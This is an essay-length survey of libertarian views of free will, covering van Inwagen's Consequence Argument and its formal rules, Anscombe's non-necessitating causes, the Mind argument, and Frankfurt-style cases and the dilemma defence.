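# Libertarian free will: why it needs indeterminism, and why indeterminism is not enough

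## What do libertarians about free will claim?

Libertarianism about free will is the view that people sometimes choose freely, and that no choice could be free if the past and the laws of nature had already settled it. It is unrelated to the political doctrine of the same name. Libertarians accept *incompatibilism*, the thesis that free will cannot exist if determinism is true, and also claim that free will does exist. As Botham puts it in *Libertarianism*, someone actually performs a free action. Philosophers who accept incompatibilism without the second claim often conclude that nobody is free. *Compatibilism* is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Thomas Hobbes, David Hume and John Stuart Mill held it, and so did most English-speaking philosophers of the twentieth century, according to Peter van Inwagen (2009) in *The Powers of Rational Beings*.

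In this debate, free will is a power over one's own choices. Van Inwagen explains it by picturing time as a road with forks in it. Someone deciding what to do stands at a fork, and she has free will if she is at least sometimes able to take more than one branch. A branch can seem open when it is not. For example, John may be wondering whether to leave a room, unaware that the door is locked and he cannot leave. Some libertarians care less about how many branches are open than about whether the choice originates in the agent, but all of them think determinism would rule out something that freedom requires.

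### Determinism, indeterminism and chance

*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. More exactly, if P is a complete description of the world at some moment and L is a complete statement of the laws, then P and L together logically entail every truth about what happens afterwards. Given P, something could happen differently only if there were a miracle, a break in the laws, between that moment and the different event. Van Inwagen draws a deterministic world as a single road, with other roads that come very close but never touch it, so that from a distance the drawing looks like a fork. People in such a world could likewise believe that they faced several possible futures, because nobody sees more than a few of the causes at work.

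*Indeterminism* is the denial of determinism. It holds that at some moments more than one future is possible, given the past and the laws of nature. A single atom in a distant galaxy that might decay now or later would make this true, but would not contribute to anyone's freedom. Mayr (2022), in *Anscombe and Intentional Agency Incompatibilism (for human and animal agents)*, points out that incompatibilists fear determinism in the processes connected with human choice and action. Indeterminism elsewhere in the universe does not remove that fear. Libertarians need an *undetermined choice*, one that the past and the laws did not settle before the agent made it.

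When several futures are possible, some may be more likely than others. An *objective chance* is a probability that belongs to the world itself and does not merely reflect our ignorance. The 1 in 52 probability that a face-down card is the ace of spades is not an objective chance, because the card's identity is already settled. On the usual reading of quantum physics, a radium atom does have an objective chance of decaying, about one half over 1,600 years, because nothing in or around the atom determines when it will decay.

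### Alice's choice

Someone has asked Alice a direct question, and she must now choose between lying and telling the truth. She has reasons for each, since she would lose something by telling the truth and a lie would wrong the person who asked. Everything that has happened up to this moment, including the state of her brain, her character and her weighing of the reasons, is consistent, together with the laws of nature, with either choice. The two need not be equally probable, and the chance that she will tell the truth might be nine in ten. Van Inwagen invented Alice in *Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2000) for an argument about what would happen if the same moment of choice were repeated many times.

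When someone tells the truth, libertarians who think she chose freely usually add that she could have lied, even with the past and the laws of nature exactly as they were. They mean more than that she would have lied if she had wanted to more, or if her parents had raised her differently. In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) defends a version of this idea, named after the philosopher Carl Ginet, on which our freedom is "the freedom to add to the given past".

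### Undetermined, uncaused, unpredictable

In *Causality and Determination* (1971), her inaugural lecture at Cambridge, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that causes need not necessitate their effects, so an undetermined event can still have a cause. For most of the history of philosophy, almost everyone would have taken "undetermined" to mean "uncaused". Anscombe traced the assumption that causes necessitate their effects from Aristotle through Spinoza and Hobbes to Hume and Kant. She held that what all causes have in common is that their effects derive from them, as a child comes from its parents. That A came from B does not imply that, given B, A had to come.

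One of Anscombe's examples is infection. If I have a single contact with someone who has a contagious disease, and I then fall ill with it, we suppose that I caught it from him. Yet if I had asked a doctor before I fell ill, he could only have said that maybe I would get it and maybe not. An obvious reply is that the doctor does not know all the conditions, and that a full list would show the illness was inevitable. Anscombe answered that there may or may not be such a list, and that we can know what we mean by calling the contact the cause without finding out.

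She then took a case from the physicist Richard Feynman where ignorance is not the issue. A bomb is wired to a Geiger counter near some radioactive material, and it will explode if the counter reaches a certain reading. Nothing settles in advance whether it will. But if the bomb does go off, there is no doubt about the cause. Anscombe called a cause of this kind non-necessitating: it can fail to produce its effect even when nothing interferes. She accepted that some causes do necessitate their effects, and gave untreated rabies as an example. Her thesis, as Helen Steward reports it in *What does Causality have to do with Necessity?* (2022), was that identifying causation with necessity is simply baseless. So an undetermined choice might have causes, and Alice's reasons might be among them.

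An event can be determined even though nobody can predict it. Anscombe described a ball shot, along with many others, into a space above a row of pipes. It hits walls and other balls on the way, and the smallest error in the initial measurements multiplies with each impact, so nobody could calculate which pipe it will land in. If Newton's mechanics were the whole truth, there would still have been only one pipe it could land in. An undetermined process can also be predictable in practice. The flashes that light a luminous watch dial follow only a statistical law, yet the glow is dependable. Alice's friends may therefore be right to bet heavily on her honesty even though her choice is undetermined. But nobody could deduce her choice with certainty, even from complete knowledge of the past and the laws of nature.

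### Two tasks and a dilemma

Libertarians have to show both that a free choice must be undetermined and that an undetermined choice can be under the agent's control. But whatever helps with one task seems to hinder the other.

If the past and the laws of nature determined that Alice would tell the truth, then conditions long before her birth already left no other possibility. She has no say over those conditions or the laws, so it is hard to see how what follows from them could be up to her. But an undetermined choice also raises a difficulty, which van Inwagen illustrates with Jane, who is hesitating over whether to confess a lie. He imagines an electrical pulse travelling along a pathway in her brain towards a fork, though he admits that the physiology is fanciful. If the pulse goes left she will confess, if it goes right she will keep silent, and nothing determines which way it will go.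 Van Inwagen argues that if the pulse goes left, that just happens, because if Jane had done something to make it go left, its going left would have been determined.

Every choice is either determined or undetermined. If neither kind can be up to the person who makes it, no choice is up to anyone. Anyone who believes in free will must therefore hold that at least one kind can be. Compatibilists think a determined choice can be up to the person who makes it, while libertarians think an undetermined choice can be. Sceptics about free will think neither can, and conclude that free will is impossible.

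Van Inwagen's case against undetermined control assumes that an outcome is up to an agent only if she can make it inevitable, which he calls plausible but does not prove. Anscombe's account of causes gives a reason to doubt this. Somebody who passes on an infection brings about an illness without making it inevitable, and perhaps Jane can bring about her confession in the same way. This helps libertarians only a little, because the radioactive material also brought about the explosion without making it inevitable, and nobody thinks the explosion was up to the material.

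### Indispensable but insufficient

Near the end of her lecture, Anscombe said that we cannot make sense of our claim to be free unless the physical world is indeterministic, but that indeterminism is certainly not enough to make us free.

Anscombe argued that freedom requires indeterminism because our actions are mostly physical movements, and if processes we do not control predetermine those movements, our freedom is "perfectly illusory". She dismissed the many attempts since Kant to reconcile freedom with physical determinism as "so much gobbledegook", or else as leaving the freedom unreal. A compatibilist will reply that the processes leading to Alice's speaking include her own thinking and wanting, and that she controls what her mouth does through them. Libertarians therefore need an argument that this sort of control is not enough, and Anscombe did not give one in the lecture. She did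 suggest that the voluntary conduct of animals we do not call free may also depend on indeterminism. Mayr examines several ways of supporting this wider claim and finds that none works, at least once we look beyond human beings.

Anscombe gave a reason why indeterminism is not enough for freedom. The philosopher C. D. Broad had argued in 1934 that whatever happens without being determined is accidental, so undetermined human actions would be accidents. Anscombe agreed that there is something accidental about Feynman's bomb, since the material merely happened to give off enough particles to set it off. But freedom, she wrote, "at least involves the power of acting according to an idea", and indeterministic physics contains nothing to which we could ascribe such a power. When Alice tells the truth, she acts on a thought, perhaps that the person asking deserves an honest answer, whereas an atom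 decays without any thought. Anscombe allowed that physical chance may be the only physical correlate of free action, but she denied that freedom is the same thing as chance or a product of it.

This seems right about what the atom lacks. But it does not resolve the worry about chance, because Alice would be acting on an idea whichever way she chose. If she lied, she would do so to avoid the consequences of telling the truth. Either act would make sense given her reasons, and we still have no account of what made one happen rather than the other. The requirement is also not unique to libertarianism, since compatibilists too think that free agents act on ideas and see no reason why people in a deterministic world could not do so.

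Anscombe took an objection from the laws of physics more seriously. Quantum laws give the statistics for large numbers of events, so if the will pushed enough undetermined events in one direction, the statistics would come out wrong and free choice would break the laws of nature. She replied with an analogy. A glass box full of tiny coloured particles is constantly shaken, and the small patches of colour that form obey statistical laws. Yet the word "Coca-Cola" is always legible on one side of the box, in letters that keep changing in size, colour and position. She suggested that the patches can still obey their laws because the word doesn't require any particular patch, just as an action doesn't require any particular train of minute events. The reply works if the laws cover only the small patches. If they also give a probability for every arrangement of the whole box, a word that never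 goes away would be extremely improbable and would count as evidence against the laws.

### The accounts on offer

When philosophers thought that all causation was deterministic, anyone who believed in undetermined choices had to call them uncaused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will*, the idea that causes need not determine their effects became popular only in the twentieth century. Libertarians could then say that undetermined choices have causes. On a *non-causal account*, a free choice needs no cause. On an *event-causal account*, the agent's reasons and other mental states cause the choice without determining it. On an *agent-causal account*, the agent herself causes the choice, as an enduring thing rather than a series of events.

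Compatibilists reject all of these, because they do not think a free choice has to be undetermined. Sceptics agree with libertarians that determinism rules out free will, but think that nothing one could add to an undetermined choice would make it the agent's own.

Libertarians also need a reason to believe that we are free. Physics and the study of the brain bear on whether our choices are undetermined. Van Inwagen appeals to the experience of deciding. If you hear a click that may have been the only door locking, you can try to decide whether to test the handle, but you can no longer try to decide whether to leave. He concludes that deliberation requires the belief that more than one course is open. He grants that this does not make the belief true, since creatures who could not deliberate would soon starve, and evolution might have given us a useful illusion. He still holds that our choices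 are undetermined and sometimes up to us. He says he does not understand how both can be so, and accepts this as "the smallest mystery available".

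## Why would a free choice have to be undetermined?

Van Inwagen's Consequence Argument is the best-known attempt to supply the argument that Anscombe left out. If determinism is true, our choices follow from the remote past and the laws of nature. We have no say over either, and van Inwagen concludes that we have no say over what follows from them. Alice's thoughts and wants would follow from them too, so by this argument she would have no say over her choice even though it came about through her thinking.

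In *Thinking about Free Will* (2017), van Inwagen recalls that the idea came to him in 1965, when a fellow graduate student, Myles Brand, told him that most philosophers thought free will and determinism were compatible. He imagined a prisoner in a deterministic world who will in fact stay in her cell, and asked what it would take for her to be able to escape. Any future in which she escapes must break off abruptly from the actual past, continue a past that was different all the way back to the Big Bang, or obey different laws of nature. Van Inwagen thinks it obvious that she cannot bring about any of these futures.

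Van Inwagen had great trouble publishing the Consequence Argument because referees thought its conclusion was known to be false. In a 2009 survey, 59.1 per cent of the philosophers who responded still accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, against 13.7 per cent for libertarianism. Van Inwagen suspects that many of these compatibilists meant only that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism. That view owes much to Harry Frankfurt's examples of people who seem responsible although they could not have done otherwise, but the Consequence Argument is about the ability to choose otherwise.

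### The formal argument

Van Inwagen also gave the argument a formal version, in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983). He wrote *Np* to mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. The sign □p means that p is necessarily true, so that it could not have been false under any circumstances. An arrow stands for "if ... then", and p → q is false only when p is true and q is false. Van Inwagen used two rules of inference:

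- *Alpha*: from □p, infer Np.
- *Beta*: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Alpha is hard to dispute, since nobody has a choice about whether two and two make four. Beta looks almost as safe. If nobody has a choice about whether a dam will burst, or about whether the village will flood if it does, then it seems nobody has a choice about whether the village will flood.

Let P be a complete description of the world at some moment before there were any people, L a complete statement of the laws of nature, and A the truth that Alice tells the truth. The derivation has seven steps, as Hausmann (2025), in *How to Make Beta Better*, sets it out:

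1. □((P & L) → A). This follows from determinism.
2. □(P → (L → A)). This is step 1 in another form.
3. N(P → (L → A)). This follows from step 2 by Alpha.
4. NP. This is a premise: nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. N(L → A). This follows from steps 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL. This is a premise: nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NA. This follows from steps 5 and 6 by Beta.

So Alice had no choice about telling the truth. The derivation does not depend on what A is about, so it applies to any other truth, and under determinism nobody has ever had a choice about anything. The argument rules out only the combination of determinism and free will, as the University of Notre Dame's lecture slides *Free will, determinism, & indeterminism* point out. It does not show that determinism is false or that anyone is free.

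Ted Warfield, in a 2000 paper that Information Philosopher excerpts, objected that van Inwagen's argument does not establish incompatibilism, the view that free will could not exist in any deterministic world. That conclusion requires premises that are necessarily true, and van Inwagen had defended only their truth. If it merely happens to be true that nobody has a choice about the laws, some other deterministic world might still contain free people. This gap looks repairable, because van Inwagen now states his assumptions as principles about which possible worlds a person could have made actual, and shows that these are necessarily true if they are true at all. Alicia Finch has also answered Warfield, along with a related objection that a deterministic world might have no past before there were people. She relies on the claim that a person acts freely only if they are able to act at one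 time and do act at another.

### The coin nobody tossed

Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a more serious fault in 1996. They showed that Alpha and Beta together yield a rule called agglomeration, which lets us infer N(p & q) from Np and Nq. The formula p → (q → (p & q)) is a truth of logic, so by Alpha nobody has a choice about it. Given Np, Beta yields N(q → (p & q)). Given Nq as well, applying Beta again yields N(p & q).

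Suppose someone has a fair coin that she could toss but never does. The coin does not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, because nobody can make a fair coin land heads. The same goes for its not landing tails. But the owner did have a choice about whether it landed neither heads nor tails, because she could have tossed it. Agglomeration therefore leads from two truths to a falsehood. Since Alpha is not in doubt, Beta must be invalid.

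The example depends on what it takes to have a choice about something. Jason Turner adopts a reading from Finch and Warfield's *The Mind Argument and Libertarianism* (1998), on which I have a choice about a truth if I could have acted so as to ensure that it was false. Tossing a coin does not ensure heads, so on this reading nobody had a choice about the coin's not landing heads. Van Inwagen responded by redefining Np to mean that p is true and that no human being has ever been able to do anything such that, if they had done it, p *might* have been false. The owner was able to toss the coin, and if she had, it might have landed heads. She therefore did have a choice about its not landing heads, and the counterexample's premises are no longer true.

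Another counterexample might still turn up, and van Inwagen admitted he was less sure of the revised rule than he had once been of the original. Hausmann answers this doubt by proving the revised rule from the standard logic of counterfactuals (statements about what would have happened). He starts from an equivalent definition due to Michael Huemer: Np means that p is true and would still be true if anyone did any of the things they are able to do. Suppose that Np and N(p → q). Take any person and anything she is able to do. If she did it, p would still be true, and so would "if p then q". Whatever follows logically from things that would be true would also be true, so q would be true. This holds for every person and every such act, so Nq follows.

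That leaves the two premises, which the new definition makes stronger. When N was defined in terms of ensuring, NL meant that nobody could have made sure that the laws were different. It now means that nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, the laws might have been different. A compatibilist can deny this without claiming that people have magical powers.

### Would have, if she had wanted to

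Some compatibilists take "Alice could have lied" to mean that she would have lied if she had wanted to or tried to. This is compatible with determinism, because the conditional is about a situation slightly different from the actual one. The reading fits how we test other abilities, since we find out whether people can swim by seeing what happens when they try. It also distinguishes Alice from someone with a gag in her mouth, who would fail to lie if she tried. List adds in *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* that if Alice told the truth because she wanted to, her honesty does not look like luck just because she would have done something else had she wanted something else.

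List still rejects the conditional reading because he thinks it waters down the idea of a fork in the road, on which our sense of ourselves as responsible agents depends. The conditional can also be true of someone who lacks the ability. A man terrified of spiders might be unable to choose to pick one up, even though he would pick it up if he chose to. Compatibilists can reply that Alice is different, since she would have chosen to lie if the reasons for lying had been better, whereas no reason would move the man with the phobia. That seems a real difference, but the libertarian will say that it still does not give Alice two open branches with her reasons as they were.

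The conditional reading does not by itself defeat the Consequence Argument, because Hausmann's proof of the revised rule works whatever "able to" means. Suppose that Alice told the truth in a deterministic world but was able, in the conditional sense, to lie. If she had lied, P and L could not both have been true, because together they entail that she told the truth. So a compatibilist who accepts this reading must also say that if Alice had lied, as she was able to, the past or the laws would have been different.

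### Power over the past and the laws

David Lewis accepted that consequence in *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981). He held that if Alice had lied, the past would have been the same until shortly before her choice. Then some small event, perhaps in her brain, would have happened contrary to the actual laws, and the lie would have followed. On Lewis's view, Alice is able to do something such that, if she did it, one of the actual laws would not have held. But she is not able to break a law, meaning to do something that itself violates a law or causes a violation, because the small event would have come before her choice and she would not have caused it. On this view, our strong feeling that nobody has power over the laws of nature is about breaking them, while van Inwagen's premise needs the claim that nobody can do anything such that, if they did it, a law would not have held. Huemer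 tried to refute Lewis and establish the premises. In *Reply to Huemer on the Consequence Argument* (2002), Beebee accepted that the argument is valid but denied that Huemer had succeeded.

Van Inwagen tries to show that Lewis's position is hard to accept. Suppose that at five o'clock the past and the laws already settle that Tim will drink a third martini at 7:07. The next day Sophie, who believes in both determinism and free will, tells him that he ought to have stopped at two and that he was able to. She must then hold that at five o'clock Tim had an ability he would exercise only if something causally impossible happened first. If she would rather keep the laws fixed, she must say that Tim was able to stop at two, and that if he had, the entire past would have been different. People often accuse libertarians of believing in "contra-causal freedom". Van Inwagen replies that Sophie is the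 one who believes in it, since libertarians think everything we do is consistent with the past and the laws.

He adds a puzzle about promising. Suppose you believe, perhaps because a time-traveller told you, that you will answer "Yes" to an important question, and a friend begs you to promise to say "No". You refuse because you will not say "No" unless something causally impossible happens. But if you agree with Sophie, you also think you are able to say "No", so why refuse? Van Inwagen is not sure of the best answer. One possible answer is that we should not promise what we firmly expect not to do, whether or not we are able to do it. In that case, the puzzle is not specific to compatibilists.

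He advises compatibilists to accept the consequence and argue that it is harmless. The miracle could be inconspicuous. Hume remarked that a feather rising in a wind slightly too weak to lift it would be as real a miracle as a house rising into the air. The miracle would also never occur, because if Tim is determined to have three martinis, he is also determined not to exercise his ability to stop at two. Van Inwagen compares a pane of glass that is causally determined never to break. Nobody is puzzled that the glass would break if a brick struck it, and that in that case it would not have been determined never to break.

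A pane of glass is fragile even if nothing ever hits it. Compatibilists think that a person can likewise have the ability to choose otherwise without ever using it. Libertarians think that someone who is choosing must also have the other choice open to her in exactly the circumstances she is in. Neither view contradicts itself, and van Inwagen does not expect any argument to settle the matter. He describes what he is doing as "counting costs". Libertarians can fairly claim that compatibilists must say strange things about the past or the laws of nature, but not that they have refuted compatibilism.

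### Alternatives at the level of the agent

List offers compatibilists a way to keep genuine alternatives. He agrees with libertarians that a free agent must have more than one possible course of action, but says that whether she does is not a question for physics. The same system can be deterministic when we describe it in full physical detail and indeterministic when we describe it more coarsely.

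He illustrates this with a toy model of a system that is in one exact state at each of six moments. Its possible histories never branch, so the exact state at the start fixes all the later ones. But we can group similar exact states together, as we do when we say that somebody wants chocolate, which many different arrangements of neurons could make true. Two histories can pass through the same group at one moment and different groups at the next, so if we describe the system only by its groups, its histories do branch. Alice's complete psychological state might therefore leave open whether she will lie, even if the exact state of her brain and surroundings settles it.

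One objection is that this branching merely reflects our ignorance of the exact state. List answers that whether a level is deterministic depends on the states at that level, and that there is no special reason to count only the physical level. Psychology and economics explain what people do by treating them as choosing among options, and he thinks we should believe in those options for the same reason we believe in other things our best sciences cannot do without. He and Marcus Pivato also describe a hypothetical world with infinitely many levels, alternately deterministic and indeterministic, which has no bottom level that could settle whether the world is deterministic.

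This shows that physical determinism is consistent with branching at a higher level, but it is less clear that it answers van Inwagen. List accepts that psychological facts depend wholly on physical ones, so P and L still entail that Alice tells the truth, and the seven steps still lead to their conclusion if nobody has a choice about P or L. To avoid this conclusion, he must say that "having a choice" concerns only what is possible at the level of agency. A libertarian will reply that Alice chooses in one exact state of the world, not in a group of similar ones, and that only one choice can follow from that state. The coarse description of a deterministic roulette wheel also branches, but the wheel has no options. List answers that agents, unlike roulette wheels, have options because our best theories of them represent them as choosing. He concedes that determinism at the psychological level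 would rule out free will, so he, like libertarians, has to explain how a choice can be Alice's if her state of mind did not settle it.

### The Mind argument

Beta is awkward for libertarians when we apply it to an agent's reasons. Van Inwagen came to think that the principles behind incompatibilism also imply that if you see every reason to do one thing and none to do another, you cannot do the other. He concluded that we choose freely only when we deliberate and find no obvious answer about which reasons should prevail. On this view, someone who picks up a ringing telephone without a thought could not have let it ring. Daniel Dennett, a compatibilist, thanked him for "the lovely *reductio* of incompatibilism". Van Inwagen thinks we may still be responsible for much that we do unfreely. A politician who can no longer refuse a bribe may have become that way through free choices he made as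 a young man.

The *Mind argument* goes further and rules out even the choices that van Inwagen allowed. It is named after the journal *Mind*, where, as Peped notes, objections of this kind often appeared. Let R be the truth that Alice has the reasons and other mental states that lead to her choice. Suppose she had no choice about having them, so NR is true. These reasons led her to tell the truth, but they might not have.

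Van Inwagen argues that Alice had no choice about whether those reasons would lead her to tell the truth. He compares her case to a device with a button, a red light and a green light. When you press the button, one of the lights comes on, and nothing determines which. If the red light comes on, you had no choice about whether it would come on if you pressed the button. The same reasoning applied to Alice gives N(R → A). Beta then gives NA, which means she had no choice about telling the truth. Defenders of the argument concluded that free will requires determinism. Anyone who also accepts the Consequence Argument must conclude that free will is impossible.

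Finch and Warfield replied that the Mind argument is invalid because it depends on the original Beta, to which the untossed coin is a counterexample. The original Consequence Argument has the same flaw, but they hold that only the Consequence Argument can be repaired. David Widerker had proposed a safer rule in 1987: from Np and □(p → q), infer Nq. If determinism is true, the past and the laws together necessitate what Alice does, so with this rule the Consequence Argument needs only the premise N(P & L), that nobody has a choice about the two taken together. Alice's reasons do not necessitate her choice, so using Widerker's rule against libertarians requires something that does. The obvious candidate is the conjunction of R with R → A, which makes the premise N(R & (R → A)). A libertarian who follows Finch and Warfield rejects this premise. It does not follow from NR and N(R → A), just as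 having no choice about heads and none about tails does not mean having no choice about the pair.

The coin helps libertarians less than this suggests. Its owner had a choice about the pair because she could have tossed the coin. If Alice already has her reasons and cannot change them, she can falsify the conjunction only by having those reasons and not telling the truth. But according to the premise N(R → A), she had no choice about that. A libertarian who accepts N(R → A) therefore has no explanation of how Alice could have a choice about the conjunction, and it would be better to reject N(R → A).

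Van Inwagen's new definition of N supports the same conclusion. The revised Beta is valid, so libertarians can no longer object to the rule. But N(R → A) now means that nobody was able to do anything such that Alice might have had those reasons and not told the truth. If she was able to lie, N(R → A) is false. The device no longer supports it either, because whoever pressed the button did something after which the green light might have come on. The cases also differ in a way that does not depend on definitions, since the light comes on after the person has acted, whereas Alice's choice is itself something she does. Nobody controls an undetermined result once they have acted, but it does not follow that nobody controls an undetermined act.

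Yet the new definition makes the premise easy to deny for a reason that should not comfort libertarians. By the same standard, it is false that nobody has a choice about a tossed coin's landing heads, even though the person who tosses it plainly does not control how it lands. So escaping this form of the Mind argument does not show that the choice was up to Alice. One can still argue directly that she was not able to lie, as van Inwagen does by imagining her choice replayed many times. Finch (2012) returns to the Mind argument in *Against Libertarianism*, offering a new version as a dilemma. Either nothing in the laws of nature grounds an agent's acting freely, which she thinks has unacceptable consequences, or the Consequence Argument is unsound. If people act freely and the Consequence Argument is sound, she argues, a vicious regress follows.

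## Must the agent have been able to choose otherwise, or only be the source of the choice?

If the Consequence Argument is sound, nobody in a deterministic world is ever able to choose otherwise. How much that matters depends on what a free choice requires. Many libertarians hold that Alice tells the truth freely only if she was also able to lie. Others put more weight on the *source condition*, the requirement that a free choice originate in the agent and not in factors outside her control.

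Ordinary free choices seem to meet both requirements, but a choice can meet one without the other. John Locke imagined a man who is carried, asleep, into a locked room with a person he longs to see. He wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays. He could not have left, but his staying comes from his own wishes. Suppose instead that a hypnotist has planted in Alice all her reasons for lying and for telling the truth, without settling which she will act on. She may be able to choose either way, but it is doubtful that she is the source of what she does.

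The man in Locke's example decided to stay in the room, but nothing prevented him from deciding to leave and trying the door. So the example doesn't show that a choice can be someone's own without alternatives, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) points out. To show that, we need a case in which the choice itself was unavoidable.

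### Black and Jones

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, tried to give an example of someone who is morally responsible for a choice despite having no alternative. Such an example would refute a principle that almost everyone on both sides of the debate then accepted, that nobody is morally responsible for an act they were unable to avoid. If people are responsible only for what they do freely, it would also be an example of a free choice without alternatives.

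Frankfurt began with a case in which Jones has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of fear, we do not hold him responsible. But if he acts only on his earlier decision, he seems as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even if the threat would have been enough to move him. Frankfurt concluded that a threat excuses people when it explains what they did, and that merely closing off the alternatives does not excuse them.

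A critic can object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and take the penalty, so Frankfurt changed the example. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his intentions. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones will decide otherwise, Black will make him decide as Black wishes, by a potion, by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, and Black never intervenes. Jones could not have decided otherwise, yet everything happened just as it would have without Black, and it seems unreasonable to excuse Jones. Frankfurt added that a machine, or natural forces with no design behind them, could play Black's part.

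Frankfurt proposed instead that people are not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. He considered leaving out "only", but saw that incompatibilists could then argue much as before, since people whose actions are determined act because of the same causes that rule out their alternatives. With "only" included, someone whose action is determined may still be responsible if he does what he really wants to do. But the story of Black does not support this last claim, because Black played no part in what Jones did, whereas under determinism the past and the laws of nature produce the choice.

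Some defenders of the old principle answer that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have failed to decide *on his own*. John Martin Fischer called such small alternatives "flickers of freedom" and argued that they are too slight to make anyone responsible. If Jones had failed to decide on his own, Black would have controlled him. A few philosophers reply that the flicker matters because it indicates that nothing determined what Jones did. But then the absence of determination is what matters, and the alternative is only a sign of it. Frankfurt's libertarian admirers believe something close to this.

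### The dilemma

Black needs a way to tell when to step in. Frankfurt called him "an excellent judge of such things", and suggested in a footnote that Black might rely on a twitch that has always appeared on Jones's face before Jones decided on one option and never before he decided on the other. Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet each found a difficulty with this, which Hunt and Shabo (2013), in *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing*, call the dilemma defence.

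Suppose the twitch signals the decision Black wants. Jones twitches, so Black does nothing. If the twitch, or the brain state behind it, determines the decision, then Jones's choice had a deterministic cause that he did not control, and an incompatibilist will not agree that he was responsible. If the twitch does not determine the decision, Jones could have twitched and then decided the other way. Black would still have done nothing, so Jones was able to choose otherwise. Either way, the case is not a clear example of someone who is responsible but could not have chosen otherwise.

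Frankfurt noted in a footnote that earlier events need not have determined the twitch. This does not help, because the problem is the link between the twitch and the decision, and a twitch is not something that Jones does. Fischer argued that even if the twitch determines the decision and Jones is therefore not responsible, Black's idle presence cannot be what excuses him, so the lack of alternatives that Black imposes is irrelevant. Fischer may be right about that, but if Jones is not responsible, the case is not a counterexample to the principle that responsible people could have done otherwise.

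The dilemma has a weak point. Someone who denies that a determined Jones is responsible needs a reason, and the reason many incompatibilists have given is that determinism takes away alternatives. They cannot use that reason here without assuming the principle in dispute. They need an independent one, and the obvious candidate is that a determined choice has its source outside the agent.

### Cases without a telltale sign

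Alfred Mele and David Robb tried to escape the dilemma by removing the sign. In *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases* (1998), they described a man, Bob, who decides to steal a car through his own indeterministic deliberation. Some time earlier, Black started an unconscious process in Bob's brain that will deterministically cause him to decide to steal the car at one precise moment, unless he makes that decision at that moment through his own deliberation. He does, so the process does not cause his decision. Black never has to watch for a sign or predict what Bob will do. To keep Bob from making a contrary decision at the same moment, the process also disables the neural pathways he would need for it.

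Ginet and Palmer (2010), in *On Mele and Robb's Indeterministic Frankfurt-Style Case*, answered that the example lacks some of the features it needs and still faces the dilemma. Widerker and Carlos Moya have pressed the difficulty by asking what the planted process is doing at the moment of decision. If it has stopped, it no longer guarantees that Bob will decide to steal. If it is still running, it is hard to see what keeps it from causing the decision, which would then have a deterministic cause. Mele and Robb stipulate that Bob's brain gives precedence to his own deliberation when the two processes coincide, but the critics doubt that this is possible.

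Blocking the pathways also makes it unclear whether Bob's deliberation is still undetermined. Derk Pereboom compares it to an atom that could swerve at random as it falls but is falling down a tube that fits it exactly. Moya adds that Bob no longer responds to reasons in the right way. If he had learned that the car had a device that kills thieves, the same deliberation would still have ended in a decision to steal it.

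Pereboom and David Hunt have a more promising design. Joe is considering whether to claim a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He could decide against it only if he first attended more closely to the moral reasons, and even then he might still decide to cheat. A device in his brain will make him decide to cheat if his attention ever reaches that level. The device blocks no pathway and does not rely on a sign of the decision Joe actually makes. His attention never reaches that level, and he decides to cheat on his own. Nothing determines his decision, since he could have attended more closely to the moral reasons at any point, but he could not have decided to pay what he owed.

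Christopher Franklin and David Palmer reply that Joe could at least have avoided deciding at the exact moment he did, because the device would have taken time to work. Hunt and Shabo answer that we don't normally hold people responsible for such exactly timed decisions. We blame Joe for deciding to cheat, and that was unavoidable. Their answer seems right. A better reply for defenders of alternatives is that Joe could have thought harder about whether cheating was wrong, and that he is to blame because he didn't. Hunt and Pereboom can respond that Joe had no idea that thinking harder would have set off the device and so let him escape blame. But he didn't need to know that to see that he ought to think about it. I find the case less persuasive than its inventors do, and I doubt it will convince many defenders of alternatives.

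Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, argues that fault requires the ability to act otherwise, whether or not Frankfurt's principle is true. If something is your fault, there is something you should have done and did not do. "You should do this" is the right answer to someone deciding what to do only if she is able to do it. So if nobody has ever been able to act otherwise, nothing has ever been anybody's fault.

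To test this, van Inwagen imagines that Henry has promised to feed his cat but accepts an invitation to Camp David, and the cat starves. He then adds a neurosurgeon, Nellie, who would have reversed Henry's decision if he had decided to stay. Van Inwagen says that with Nellie in the story, "You should stay at home" is no longer the right advice, because Henry cannot follow it. Admirers of Frankfurt will find this hard to accept, since Henry neglects the cat for exactly the same reasons in both stories. Henry also still has an alternative, because he can decide to stay before Nellie reverses his decision. The argument applies at most to blame, because someone who does the right thing has not failed to do anything she should have done.

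### Source libertarianism

Frankfurt meant his story to help compatibilists, but the philosopher Eleonore Stump draws a different lesson from it. While Black stays idle, Jones's choice can be undetermined. The story would then show that an undetermined choice need not come with alternatives, and a libertarian could stop requiring alternatives and still insist on indeterminism. Fischer had argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt in this way.

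In *Moral responsibility without alternative possibilities*, Stump defends her answer to the dilemma. In her example, a neurosurgeon named Grey wants Jones to vote Republican. Whenever Jones wills to vote Republican, a sequence of neurons fires in his brain, beginning with a, b and c. When he wills to vote Democrat, a different sequence fires, beginning with x, y and z. Grey has a device that, if it detects x, y and z, interrupts that sequence and sets off the Republican one. If it detects a, b and c, it does nothing. The device responds to the start of the choice itself, so there is no earlier sign that could determine the choice.

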